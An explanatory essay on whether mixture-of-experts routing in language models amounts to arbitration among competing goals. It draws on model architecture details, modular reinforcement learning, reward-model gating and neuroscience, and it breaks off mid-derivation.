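# Does mixture-of-experts routing arbitrate among goals?

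## What is a mixture-of-experts model, and why might its experts look like competing drives?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that uses only a small part of itself for each piece of input. It contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a much smaller component, the router, which picks a few experts for each word or word fragment. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the design as standard for large language models. The design is used because it saves computation. Having more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, generally gives a model more stored knowledge and skill, but it also requires more arithmetic for every word unless most of the parameters are idle at any given moment.

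The term "expert" is older than language models, and it suited the earlier systems better. In the mixtures of around 1990, each expert was a whole network that produced a complete answer, and a gating function set how much each answer counted. Hampshire and Waibel built one such system to recognize speech sounds from six Japanese speakers. After training, five of the speakers each had their own expert. The sixth, a man, had none, and the system handled his voice with a blend of the experts for the other three men. It was possible to look at an expert in that network and say what it was for. In a modern language model, each expert is only a small part of one network and doesn't produce a complete answer.

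### Tokens, hidden states and the residual stream

A language model reads text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It represents every token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers that revise it. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 61 layers, and each hidden state has 7,168 numbers (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

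Each layer has two steps. Attention first brings information from earlier tokens into each token's hidden state. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to a vector of the original length. Each step adds its output to the hidden state, so the hidden state at any depth is its starting value plus the outputs of all earlier steps. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token, picks one, and repeats the process with the longer text.

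In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model keeps attention the same but replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones side by side, called experts. An expert in DeepSeek-V3 takes in the 7,168 numbers of a token's hidden state, computes 2,048 intermediate values and returns 7,168 numbers. It keeps no memory from one token to the next, so any information about the rest of the conversation has to be in the hidden state.

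### What the router computes

Write x for the hidden state that arrives at the layer, and E₁(x), E₂(x) and so on for the outputs of the experts. The router is a matrix W with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the hidden state gives one score per expert:

s = Wx

The layer keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest. It turns the surviving scores into routing weights g, positive numbers that usually add up to one. Then it runs only the experts that survived and adds their weighted outputs to the residual stream:

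new x = x + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), with the sum running over the k selected experts

Real models feed the router and the experts a rescaled copy of x, a detail that makes no difference to the argument.

Suppose a toy layer has four experts, selects two of them for each token, and works on hidden states of two numbers. Let x be (1, 2), and let the rows of W be (0.2, 0.4), (−0.5, 0.1), (0.5, 0.8) and (0.6, 0). The score of expert 1 is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0. The same sum gives −0.3, 2.1 and 0.6 for the others, so the layer selects experts 3 and 1. Their routing weights come from raising the constant e (about 2.718) to each selected score, which gives 8.17 and 2.72, and dividing by the total, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. If expert 3 outputs (4, 0) and expert 1 outputs (−4, 8), the layer's output is the weighted sum 0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (−4, 8) = (2, 2).

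| Expert | Score | Routing weight | Output | Weighted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | (−4, 8) | (−1, 2) |
| 2 | −0.3 | none | never computed | none |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.75 | (4, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 4 | 0.6 | none | never computed | none |

The weighted outputs add up to (2, 2), and the token leaves the layer as (3, 4). On the first coordinate, one expert contributes +3 and the other −1, which gives +2. Any two vectors add up this way, and two halves of an ordinary dense layer can cancel each other just as well, so the result need not be a compromise between the experts.

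Now let x be (3, 2). The scores become 1.4, −1.3, 3.1 and 1.8, and expert 4 replaces expert 1, although the router hasn't changed. Its scores are a linear function of the hidden state, so tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores, as Wang and colleagues show. The selection therefore follows from the hidden state that earlier layers produced.

Each mixture layer in DeepSeek-V3 also has a shared expert that processes every token, with no score or routing weight, alongside the experts selected by the router. The router puts each score through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range between 0 and 1, then scales the selected experts' scores so that they add up to one. A small correction for each expert, used for load balancing (spreading tokens evenly over the experts), affects which experts are selected but not how heavily their outputs count.

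### How many selections a real model makes

All but the first three of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers use experts. Each of these 58 layers has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, and its router selects 8 of the routed experts for each token. That makes 464 selections per token, or 464,000 selections for a text of 1,000 tokens, which is perhaps a page and a half.

Newer models have gone further. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July (Kimi, 2026), and its product site describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3". This means K3.1 Pro is the same network with more training, so it should have K3's layout. The Kimi K3 model card lists 93 layers,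 one of them dense. Each of the other 92 has 2 shared experts and 896 routed experts, 16 of which handle each token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the same counts of layers and routed experts, taken from K3's released configuration.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters in use per token | 37 billion | about 104 billion |
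| Layers with experts | 58 | 92 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 896 |
| Routed experts in the whole model | 14,848 | 82,432 |
| Routed experts selected per token in each layer | 8 | 16 |
| Routed selections per token | 464 | 1,472 |
| Routed selections per 1,000 tokens | 464,000 | 1,472,000 |

Small models follow the same pattern. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a network of 80 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion per token. Each mixture layer uses ten of its 512 routed experts and one shared expert for each token.

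DeepSeek-V3 has 58 routers, one for each mixture layer, and each router's only input is the hidden state at that layer. A router is a matrix of 256 rows and 7,168 columns, or about 1.8 million entries, so all 58 together have about 106 million parameters, less than 0.02 percent of the model. If these routers do arbitrate among goals, they do so in 58 separate places for every token, and each router can pass its result to the next only through the hidden state.

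Some layers don't learn which experts to select. In the first several layers of DeepSeek's successor model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the experts are picked by a hash function, a fixed formula that depends only on the token's identification number. The token "bank" goes to the same experts whether it comes from a loan agreement or a poem about a river, so the routing record for those layers adds no information beyond the text itself.

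The running sum has become more complicated too. DeepSeek's new model widens the residual stream into several parallel vectors and mixes them between layers. K3 uses attention residuals, which Kimi says selectively retrieve representations from across the depth of the network "rather than accumulating them uniformly". *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports the same change, with learned weights in place of the plain sum. In these models, a routing weight is a poorer guide to how much an expert's output ultimately matters, because later layers can scale that output up or down with their own weights. The formula above still describes how experts are chosen, but no longer covers everything that happens to their outputs afterwards.

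### The case for seeing drives

A psychological drive, such as hunger, is a component of the mind that favors one kind of outcome and pushes behavior toward it across situations. Many people have pictured the mind as a handful of drives competing for control, and this picture carries over easily, perhaps too easily, to mixture-of-experts models. Suppose one expert favors caution and another favors helpfulness, and a user asks for something useful but slightly dangerous. The router scores the cautious expert higher, and the model refuses. On this reading, the refusal is simply one drive prevailing over another.

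That version is oversimplified, but it is based on real features of the architecture. The most obvious is that the router excludes most experts. In any one mixture layer of DeepSeek-V3, 248 of the 256 routed experts contribute nothing to a given token, so they can be ruled out when explaining what the layer did to that token. In a dense layer, almost everything contributes a little, and it takes much more interpretive work to tell which part was responsible for what.

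Experts also compete for a limited number of places. The layer ranks their scores, so selecting one expert means leaving another out, as when expert 4 displaced expert 1 in the toy example. Selection matters more during training because an expert learns mostly from the tokens it receives, although load balancing keeps popular experts from receiving all of them.

Routing can also be recorded. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can log which experts were active for every token at every layer, and with what weights. The log is detailed, since there are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 experts out of 256 at a single layer. Most of the activity inside a neural network consists of long, unlabeled vectors. A list of numbered parts that were on or off seems much easier to interpret, and it's natural to hope that the parts correspond to something a person would care about.

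Experts could count as competing drives if some group of them, spread over many layers, reliably pushed the output toward one sort of end, and if the routers' selections determined which group prevailed when ends conflicted. The experts wouldn't need to be conscious or make plans, and a drive wouldn't need to correspond to a single expert. The formula is compatible with this reading because Eᵢ can be any function that a small network can compute. It is equally compatible with a plain division of labor, in which the experts share the work of predicting the next token and have no separate ends. Both arrangements would involve router scores, selected experts and a log of the selections, and both could be described as "competition", so the word doesn't help distinguish them.

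### An exchange on LessWrong

A December 2024 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI safety, compared experts to the parts of a mind, but the comparison soon broke down. The original post proposed that an AI system should talk like a team, with each member saying "I" only of itself, so that one member would find it easier to report another's misconduct. This reminded a reader of *The Society of Mind*, the 1986 book in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky describes the mind as a large society of simple agents. The post's author liked the comparison and wrote that Minsky's agents really resemble the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The author then imagined a self-aware mixture in which each expert would know which text it had written. The author admitted that the real process involves a great deal of mixing, and suggested crediting each paragraph to whichever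 expert seemed to have had the most control over it.

Vladimir Nesov replied that these experts are only small networks inside each layer, about 15,000 of them in DeepSeek-V3. Each does a single step of computation on a token, which Nesov called "not big enough to implement much of anything meaningful". Nesov added that individual experts are only vaguely associated with any coherent concept. The author withdrew the comparison and, in a note on the earlier comment, told readers to ignore it.

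The arithmetic supports Nesov's view of authorship. An expert belongs to one layer and can process a given token at most once. In DeepSeek-V3, a routed expert can therefore account for at most one of the 464 routed selections behind each token, about 0.2 percent, regardless of the paragraph's length. An expert might matter more than its share of the selections suggests, but it makes no sense to credit it with the whole paragraph.

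The argument from size is weaker against the idea of drives. Each of Minsky's agents is also mindless on its own, and intelligence is supposed to come from how they combine. A drive also doesn't require many steps of computation. A component that added the same small push toward refusal every time it ran would perform only one step but still favor an outcome. Whether any trained expert behaves like that is an empirical question. Nesov's remark about vague associations is also an empirical claim, and the exchange contained no evidence for or against it.

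The answer matters because routing records are easy to collect. If experts were drives, anyone with a model's weights could read its goals from the list of experts it used, without inferring them from its behavior or relying on its self-reports.

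## What would count as arbitration among goals?

Arbitration among goals means determining which of several conflicting goals will guide an action, or how much each will. Many systems have a part that selects among other parts, but most of these selectors don't arbitrate among goals.

Some selectors choose among goals. A robot vacuum with a low battery and a dirty floor can either charge or clean, and doing one delays the other. Other selectors choose among methods for a single goal, like a commuter who can follow habit or a map to get home. Still others only divide up work, like a ticket machine that sends customers to counters. The fixed formula that picks experts in DeepSeek-V4's early layers is of this third kind.

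These cases look the same in a log of selections, but they differ in whether and why the components disagree. Components with different ends can favor different actions even when both are right about every fact. If they are instead two methods for the same end, they disagree only when at least one is wrong about something. A selector that merely divides up work may have no rival proposals to compare.

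A gate can both choose among methods and divide up work. The gate in Hampshire and Waibel's speech recognizer weighed competing answers and also, in effect, assigned speakers to experts. But the same standard of correctness applied to every expert, so the gate could not favor one goal over another.

### Modules with their own rewards

The clearest cases of choosing among goals come from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error with numerical rewards. A common version, Q-learning, estimates the value of each action in each situation, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. An agent with one goal takes the action with the highest value. Modular reinforcement learning gives each goal its own module, and each module learns its own values from its own reward. The modules share one body, so the agent needs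 a rule for turning several sets of values into one action.

Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, proposed a rule under which the modules compete for control. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with several other rules in a simulated house robot that served as vacuum cleaner, smoke alarm and security camera. One module received a reward only when the robot picked up dirt, another when it reached the charging plug, and another when it put out a fire. Others received rewards for keeping strangers in view or staying out of the family's way. Each module received only the information relevant to its task. The fire module, for example, received the direction of any smoke and whether the smoke was behind a wall.

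In W-learning, every module proposes its best action together with a number, W, and the robot carries out the proposal with the highest W. Each losing module then compares what it had expected if the robot had obeyed it with what it actually got:

W moves toward Q(x, a) − (r + γ max Q(y, b))

Here x is the situation and a is the action the losing module proposed. The reward r and the new situation y followed from the winner's action, b ranges over the actions available next, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The difference measures how much the module lost because its action wasn't taken. The winner doesn't update its W. If it did, its loss would be zero, so its W would fall until another module's W was higher, and the contest would never end. Over many rounds, control of each situation passes to the module that would lose the most if another module chose the action.

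This works because a module's values rank the possible actions and also show how much the module would lose if its first choice were not taken. They therefore show where it can compromise with little loss, as Humphrys points out in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*.

### One disagreement, three outcomes

Suppose an agent has a food module and a safety module, and can go left, go right or wait. There is food on the left, and something dangerous near it.

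| Action | Food module | Safety module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | 4 | 1 | 5 |

If the agent adds the modules' values, it waits. Neither module ranks waiting first, so waiting is a compromise. Humphrys calls this rule "maximizing collective happiness" and notes that it can produce actions no module would have suggested.

If the agent follows the module with the highest single value, it goes left, because the food module's 10 is the largest number in the table. The safety module's −10 doesn't affect the choice.

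If the agent follows the module with the most to lose, it goes right. The food module would get 10 from going left and 0 from going right, a loss of 10. The safety module would get 2 from going right and −10 from going left, a loss of 12. Humphrys also describes a version of W-learning that calculates these losses when the agent has to choose. It starts with a random module in the lead and lets any module with a bigger loss take over. In this example, the safety module ends up in control whichever module starts.

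The agent has the same two modules with the same values in all three cases, but acts differently in each. Predicting its behavior therefore requires knowing the rule for combining its drives as well as the drives themselves.

If we multiply all the safety module's values by some factor and still add the two modules' values together, the agent goes left when the factor is below about 0.55, waits when it is between 0.55 and 4, and goes right when it is above 4. The factor changes only how much safety counts against food, not how well either module predicts food or danger. Humphrys used this kind of weighting. Increasing the difference between a module's rewards made the module stronger, so it controlled the agent in more situations, and an automated search tried different combinations of strengths.

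The results favored competition. Over long test runs, a single learner with one overall reward scored 6.3 points per 100 steps, and a hand-written program with a strict order of priorities scored 8.6. The basic form of W-learning scored 13.4, obeying the highest single value scored 15.3, and the on-the-spot version of W-learning scored 18.2. Humphrys didn't test the additive rule. The single learner also had a harder task, because it had to approximate values for 1.2 million situations with small neural networks, while most of the modules' tasks were small enough to store in tables. So the scores don't show how much of the benefit came from having distinct goals and how much came from breaking up a large problem.

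Humphrys notes that competing modules don't have to serve different goals. A designer could assemble many modules with slightly different rewards, all aimed at roughly the same problem, and let them compete.

### When many goals behave like one

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the additive rule. Each subagent has its own reward function and reports its value for each action to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest total. They showed that the agent as a whole behaves optimally if the subagents learn with the Sarsa algorithm, but not if they use Q-learning.

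Q-learning estimates what a module would get if it had control from the next step onward. The food module's 10 for going left might include the reward from a long stay beside the food, even though the safety module will move the agent away after one bite. Sarsa learns from what the agent actually does next, so the food module's estimate falls to what it will receive.

When every module's values are calculated for the same future behavior, their sum is the expected total of all the rewards. An agent that maximizes this sum acts exactly like an agent with a single reward equal to that total. Behavior alone therefore can't establish that a system has several goals and an arbitrator between them, so the evidence has to include something about the system's internal parts.

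### An agent with four needs

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues built an agent along these lines and compared it with an undivided one. The journal paper that followed, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested the idea in a wider range of environments. The task was homeostasis, which means keeping internal quantities near a target, as a body does with temperature or blood sugar.

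The agent moves around a grid containing four resources, each concentrated around its own spot. It has an internal level for each resource. Each level starts at 0.5, has a target of 5, and falls by 0.004 at every step. Stepping onto a square raises each level by the amount of the matching resource there. If the agent stays at the best spot for one resource, the other three levels run down.

The undivided agent has one network, rewarded for reducing the agent's combined distance from all four targets. The modular agent has four smaller networks, each rewarded only for its own level. Each receives the same input as the single network, and both agents have about 1.09 million trainable parameters. To choose a move, the modular agent adds the four networks' values for each direction and normally picks the direction with the highest total.

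The reward formula, not a separate component, determines which need is most urgent. With the settings in the conference paper, each module's drive is the square of its level's distance from the target, and its reward is the fall in that drive. Reducing the distance from 4.5 to 4.4 gives a reward of 20.25 − 19.36 = 0.89, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0.4 gives 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The same small improvement brings about ten times as much reward when a need is badly neglected, so that need's module has more influence on the sum. A module's influence changes from step to step, while its target stays at 5.

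Reinforcement learners usually need a period of random moves to discover what their surroundings offer. Dulberg and colleagues varied this period from 1 step to 10,000. The undivided agent did better with a longer period, while the modular agent needed only one step to do at least as well as the best undivided agents. They propose that each module keeps learning while the agent acts on other needs, which takes it to places the module would never have chosen.

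They then disturbed the agents halfway through a run of 30,000 steps by fixing one internal level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The undivided agent lost control of the other three levels and showed no clear recovery, while the modular agent kept them steady. All four of the modular agent's networks still received the unfamiliar value as an input, so the networks for the other needs had presumably learned to give it little weight. The journal paper also found that modular agents coped well as the number of needs grew.

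This is close to what should happen when one end is removed, with the agent dropping one need and still pursuing the others. But the undivided agent had the same four needs and also met them reliably until the disturbance, so an agent can have several ends without having a separate part for each.

The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fairly describes these modules as competing when the agent selects an action, although the competition consists of adding up four numbers.

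### When the scales don't match

Adding the modules' numbers makes sense only if they are comparable. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) tested what happens when they aren't. Their agent is a simulated rabbit on a five-by-five grid, with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. Splitting the problem this way also reduces the work, because each module handles only 625 arrangements instead of the 15,625 possible for rabbit, wolf and food together. A single design can divide both goals and work, so evidence that a system divides work doesn't rule out separate goals.

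When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written that module, the additive agent's performance dropped. They cite an earlier result that treats the modules as voters and applies Arrow's impossibility theorem. With three or more actions to choose from, no rule for combining the modules' preferences can meet all of these reasonable requirements: handle any set of modules, take an action that all of them rank first, compare two actions without regard to a third, ignore the scale of each module's values, and never let one module win every time.

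Their solution is an arbitrator with its own reward. It receives 1 when the rabbit eats, 0 when the rabbit meets the wolf, and 0.5 for any other step, and it learns which module to follow in each situation. It gives control to the wolf module when the wolf is near and to the food module when the wolf is far away. Multiplying a module's rewards by ten no longer hurts performance, because the arbitrator uses only the results of following the modules, never their values.

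In this design the modules still have separate goals, but the arbitrator sets the balance between them. Two rabbits with identical modules could make different trade-offs if their arbitrators had different rewards. Simpkins and Isbell even allow the arbitrator's reward to be unrelated to the modules' rewards. A record of which module won at each step would show when the rabbit was fleeing and when it was foraging, but wouldn't directly give the score the whole agent had learned to maximize.

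### A language-model system that weighs named objectives

Engineers have also built something of this kind for language models, and they call it a mixture of experts. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model. Reward models score a language model's responses during training, so that it can be trained toward responses people prefer. Most give a single score with no explanation. ArmoRM predicts 19 separate ratings, for qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness and verbosity, and then a gate sets how much each rating counts.

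ArmoRM passes the prompt and the response through the language model Llama-3 8B and takes the final hidden state. A linear layer turns that vector into the 19 ratings. The gate, a small separate network, takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, and produces 19 positive weights that add up to one. The final score is the weighted sum of the ratings.

This example uses only two qualities and invented numbers. Response A rates 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and response B rates 0.4 and 0.9. For a math question, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, so A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.50. For a prompt that invites dangerous answers, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7, so A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.75. The ranking reverses although all four ratings are the same. ArmoRM's gate computes the weights from the prompt alone, so they can't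 be set to favor a particular response.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues also train the linear layer and the gate separately. The linear layer learns from numerical ratings of each quality. They then freeze it and the language model, and train only the gate, on pairs of responses in which one was preferred overall. The gate can learn when to give safety more weight, but training it doesn't change how ArmoRM scores safety.

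The 19 standards weren't fully separate at first. Most of the ratings rose with the length of the response, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each until the correlation disappeared. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0, while the conventional reward model whose language model it uses scored 83.6. The published comparison doesn't include a version with fixed weights, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the gate.

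*reward-lens* (2026) looks for effects of this design in ArmoRM's layers by measuring how deep in the network the score gap between a better and a worse response reaches half its final size. In Skywork, a reward model with a single score, this happened about 90 percent of the way through. In ArmoRM it happened earlier, and the depth varied much more between pairs of responses. The study attributes the difference to the gated design. The gate may be the cause, but the two models start from different versions of Llama, so comparing them can't isolate the gate's effect.

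ArmoRM is relevant to Nesov's objection that experts are too small to implement anything meaningful. Each of its objectives is one row of a linear layer, about 4,096 weights applied to a shared hidden state. Those weights are enough to represent a standard, provided the network beneath has already encoded the text's meaning in that state. An expert in DeepSeek-V3 has thousands of times as many parameters as one of these rows.

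### Two methods, one payoff

Neuroscientists also use the word "arbitration", but usually for choosing between systems that select actions rather than among goals. Many of them hold that the brain has two such systems. The model-free, or habitual, system learns from experience which actions have led to reward. The model-based system plans using an internal map of where actions lead. The habitual system needs little computation but adapts slowly, while planning needs more but adjusts at once when circumstances change. In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain resolves conflicts between the two according to how uncertain each one is.

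Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, looked for the mechanism that does this. According to Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator*, their volunteers in a brain scanner moved through rooms on a screen, going left or right twice and collecting the coins in the last room. Coins of certain colors could be exchanged for money, and the colors changed between rounds. Players had to plan when only one color paid, but could do well enough by habit when every color did.

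In the model that best fitted the players' choices, an arbitrator tracks how reliable each system's predictions have been and gives more control to the more reliable one. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) explains that the arbitrator tracks the habitual system's errors in predicting reward and the planning system's errors in predicting which situation comes next. These errors determine how the brain weights the two systems' values when it combines them.

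Suppose the planner values left at 8 and right at 2, while habit values left at 1 and right at 6. If the planner has a weight of 0.7, left comes to 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 and right to 3.2, so the player goes left. If the planner's weight falls to 0.3, left comes to 3.1 and right to 4.8, so the player goes right. The arithmetic is like ArmoRM's, with a gate, weights and a reversal. But here both sets of numbers estimate the money at the end of the round, so they can't both be correct. With perfect information the planner's and habit's values would match, while the food and safety modules' values would still differ however much the modules learned.

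Activity in two regions at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, tracked both the reliability of the systems and the comparison between them. Kim and colleagues later had 24 people play a version with either two or four options at the second step. The players generally planned more when there were more options, but when the outcomes were also hard to predict, they relied on habit instead. Difficulty and uncertainty changed how the players tried to earn money but didn't change their goal of earning it.

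Research on the brain uses "mixture of experts" and "arbitration" to describe choosing among strategies, which can obscure the difference between strategies and goals. *Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts* describes the brain as a "Mixture of Experts" whose experts propose strategies and gain control by being reliable. The monkey study *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* applies "arbitration" to choosing between learning about objects and learning about movements. Monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum, a region involved in effort, leaned toward the movement strategy and responded faster. The damage changed how they approached the task, which isn't the same as changing their goal.

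### Five tests

These systems suggest five tests for whether a selector arbitrates among goals. Three are necessary conditions, and the other two are experiments that provide evidence but can give false positives or false negatives.

| Test | What has to hold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Own standard | Each component has its own standard of success | Necessary |
| Persistence | It keeps that standard over time and across situations | Necessary |
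| Conflict | On some inputs, the components favor different actions | Necessary |
| Reweighting | Changing the weights changes which end the system serves and leaves its skill intact | Evidence |
| Removal | Removing a component removes an end and not an ability | Evidence |

The own-standard test best separates ends from methods. The four needs in Dulberg and colleagues' agent pass it because each has its own target, while the brain's two learning systems fail it because both aim at the same reward. These standards are easy to find because a programmer or an experimenter specified them, but in a network that learned its own organization, researchers would have to infer them. A separate training signal can give a component its own standard, but a component can also have one without any learning, as a thermostat does.

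A drive must persist because we can always invent a goal that fits what a component did once. The same drive must also explain what the component does later, on a different input. The component's influence can still vary. Hunger fades after a meal and is the same drive when it returns, just as a module contributes less to the sum when its level is near 5.

Arbitration among goals requires conflict. When the dirt and the fire are in the same direction, Humphrys's robot can serve both modules with one move, so there is nothing to settle. Conflict is not enough, though, because habit and planning also conflict. The disagreement must be one that would remain if every component were right about the facts. Checking this requires knowing what the losing components would have done, which is easy when every module outputs a value for every action. It is harder when the system never runs the losers,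 as with the unselected experts in a mixture layer.

Reweighting tests whether the selector's choice makes a difference. If no change of weights can alter the outcome, the selector arbitrates nothing. An experiment can miss a change that would alter it. In the food and safety example, tripling the safety module's values leaves the agent waiting, and a researcher who tried only that might conclude that the weights don't matter. A positive result can also be misleading. If all the weight shifts to habit just after the valuable coin changes from blue to red, the player will keep heading for blue coins. The player still wants money but is acting on outdated information, which a researcher could mistake for a new desire for blue coins. Checking that skill stays intact helps catch such cases, because a player who relies on outdated habits earns less.

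Removal has a similar weakness. Humphrys's robot stops putting out fires if it loses either its fire module or its smoke sensor, and an observer couldn't tell which was missing from that behavior alone. The two failures can be distinguished when another part of the robot has a use for the missing ability. If only the fire module is gone, a new module rewarded for avoiding smoke could still locate the smoke, but no module could do so without the sensor. A real drive might also share machinery with the rest of the system, so that removing it damages abilities too. ArmoRM's objectives all depend on the same language model, and a clumsy attempt to remove its safety objective could easily damage its ability to understand the text.

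## Does training set the experts against one another?

Training did set the experts against one another in the first mixtures of experts, because the designers chose an error measure that would make them compete. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) starts from the familiar problem that a single network learns several subtasks slowly, because each adjustment for one subtask disturbs what the network has learned about the others. Separate experts avoid this only if each training example changes just one or a few of them, which depends on how the designer measures error.

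### Two ways to measure the same mistake

Write d for the correct answer, oᵢ for the output of expert i, and pᵢ for the proportion that the gate assigns to it. Earlier designs compared the blend of all the outputs with the correct answer:

blended error = (d − Σ pᵢ oᵢ)²

Jacobs and colleagues proposed comparing each expert with the correct answer separately, then averaging:

separate error = Σ pᵢ (d − oᵢ)²

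Suppose the correct answer is 1, one expert outputs 0, the other outputs 2, and the gate gives each a proportion of one half. The blend is 1, so the blended error is 0. Training on the blended error therefore corrects neither expert, although both are wrong. The separate error is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and training on it moves both outputs toward 1.

If the second expert now outputs 3, the blend is 1.5, which is too high, so training on the blended error lowers both outputs. That helps the second expert, but the first was already too low and moves further from the answer. In *Lecture 15* of an introductory course on neural networks, Hinton uses a case like this to show why averaging is a bad way to train experts.

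Jacobs and colleagues call the two results cooperation and competition. With the blended error, each expert has to cancel the error the others leave, so many experts contribute to each example. Each expert has to produce the whole answer when the error is separate. The other experts can still affect how strongly training corrects it through the gate, but not the direction of the correction.

During training, the gate raises the proportion of any expert whose error is below the weighted average and lowers the proportions of the others. For example, if the target is 1 and two equally weighted experts output 0 and 3, their squared errors are 1 and 4. The average is 2.5, so the gate raises the first expert's proportion.

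The separate error has a weakness, which is that when the proportions are equal, the worst expert gets the largest correction. In the last example, training pushes the second expert twice as hard as the first. For their experiments, Jacobs and colleagues therefore used a third measure, based on likelihood:

E = −log Σ pᵢ exp(−½ (d − oᵢ)²)

This treats each expert's output as the center of a bell curve and computes the probability that the mixture assigns to the correct answer. The correction to each expert is now its distance from the answer multiplied by its share of that probability. The shares are 0.82 for the first expert and 0.18 for the second, so the corrections are 0.82 and 0.36. The better expert now learns faster, so a small lead tends to grow.

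### How the experts divided up four vowels

The test was to tell apart four vowels spoken by 75 people, using two resonant frequencies of the voice. The vowels of "heed" and "hid" overlapped, and so did the other two. Each expert could draw only one straight boundary.

At first the gate weighted all the experts equally, and they all moved toward the same compromise boundary. Once some experts began to receive more error from one pair of vowels than from the other, they moved apart. In one run with eight experts, one ended up separating "heed" from "hid", and two others separated the second pair, their two lines together approximating a slightly curved boundary. The gate gave the other five almost no weight. Every run ended with only two or three experts in use.

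The mixtures and ordinary networks of about the same size all classified 90 percent of the test cases correctly. The mixtures learned faster, needing about 1,100 passes through the data compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for the ordinary networks. Nowlan and Hinton (1990) found in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* that, on a more complex vowel task, how the experts divided the work depended strongly on what information the gate received.

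These experts did compete, but only over which of them would handle which examples. *A Competitive Modular Connectionist Architecture* describes them as networks that "compete to learn the training patterns". They all learned from the same correct answer d, so even these experts, which were designed to compete, fail the own-standard test for arbitration among goals.

### One loss for the whole model

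Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, moved the experts inside a language model, placing a layer with up to thousands of them between two other layers and training all the parts together. The training text gives the next word but doesn't specify what the hidden state should be halfway through the network, so an expert there has no correct answer of its own to match. The layer therefore adds up its experts' weighted outputs, and training measures error only at the end of the model.

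Call that error L, the loss. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Training works backward from L to find its gradient, meaning how much L would change if each number in the network changed slightly, and then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers L. Write y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x) for the layer's output and δ for the gradient of L with respect to y. Since y contains each expert's output multiplied by its routing weight, the gradient that reaches expert i is

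∂L/∂Eᵢ = gᵢ δ

Every selected expert receives the same vector, δ, scaled by its routing weight. In the toy layer described earlier, experts 3 and 1 had routing weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and outputs of (4, 0) and (−4, 8). Suppose δ is (1, −2), so the loss would fall if the first coordinate of y went down or the second went up. Expert 3 receives (0.75, −1.5) and expert 1 receives (0.25, −0.5). Training pushes both outputs down on the first coordinate and up on the second, even though their first coordinates had opposite signs.

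A single event cannot reward one expert and penalize another here, as it could with a food module and a safety module. The modern layer has returned to the cooperative error described in 1991, which depends on the sum of the experts' outputs. If that sum is right, δ is zero and training does not change the experts, however strange their individual outputs look.

### What the router learns from

The router still makes a comparison. When the routing weights come from exponentiating and normalizing the selected scores, raising expert i's score increases gᵢ by gᵢ(1 − gᵢ) per unit and reduces every other weight gⱼ by gᵢgⱼ. Adding up the effects on the loss gives

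∂L/∂sᵢ = gᵢ (δ·Eᵢ − δ·y)

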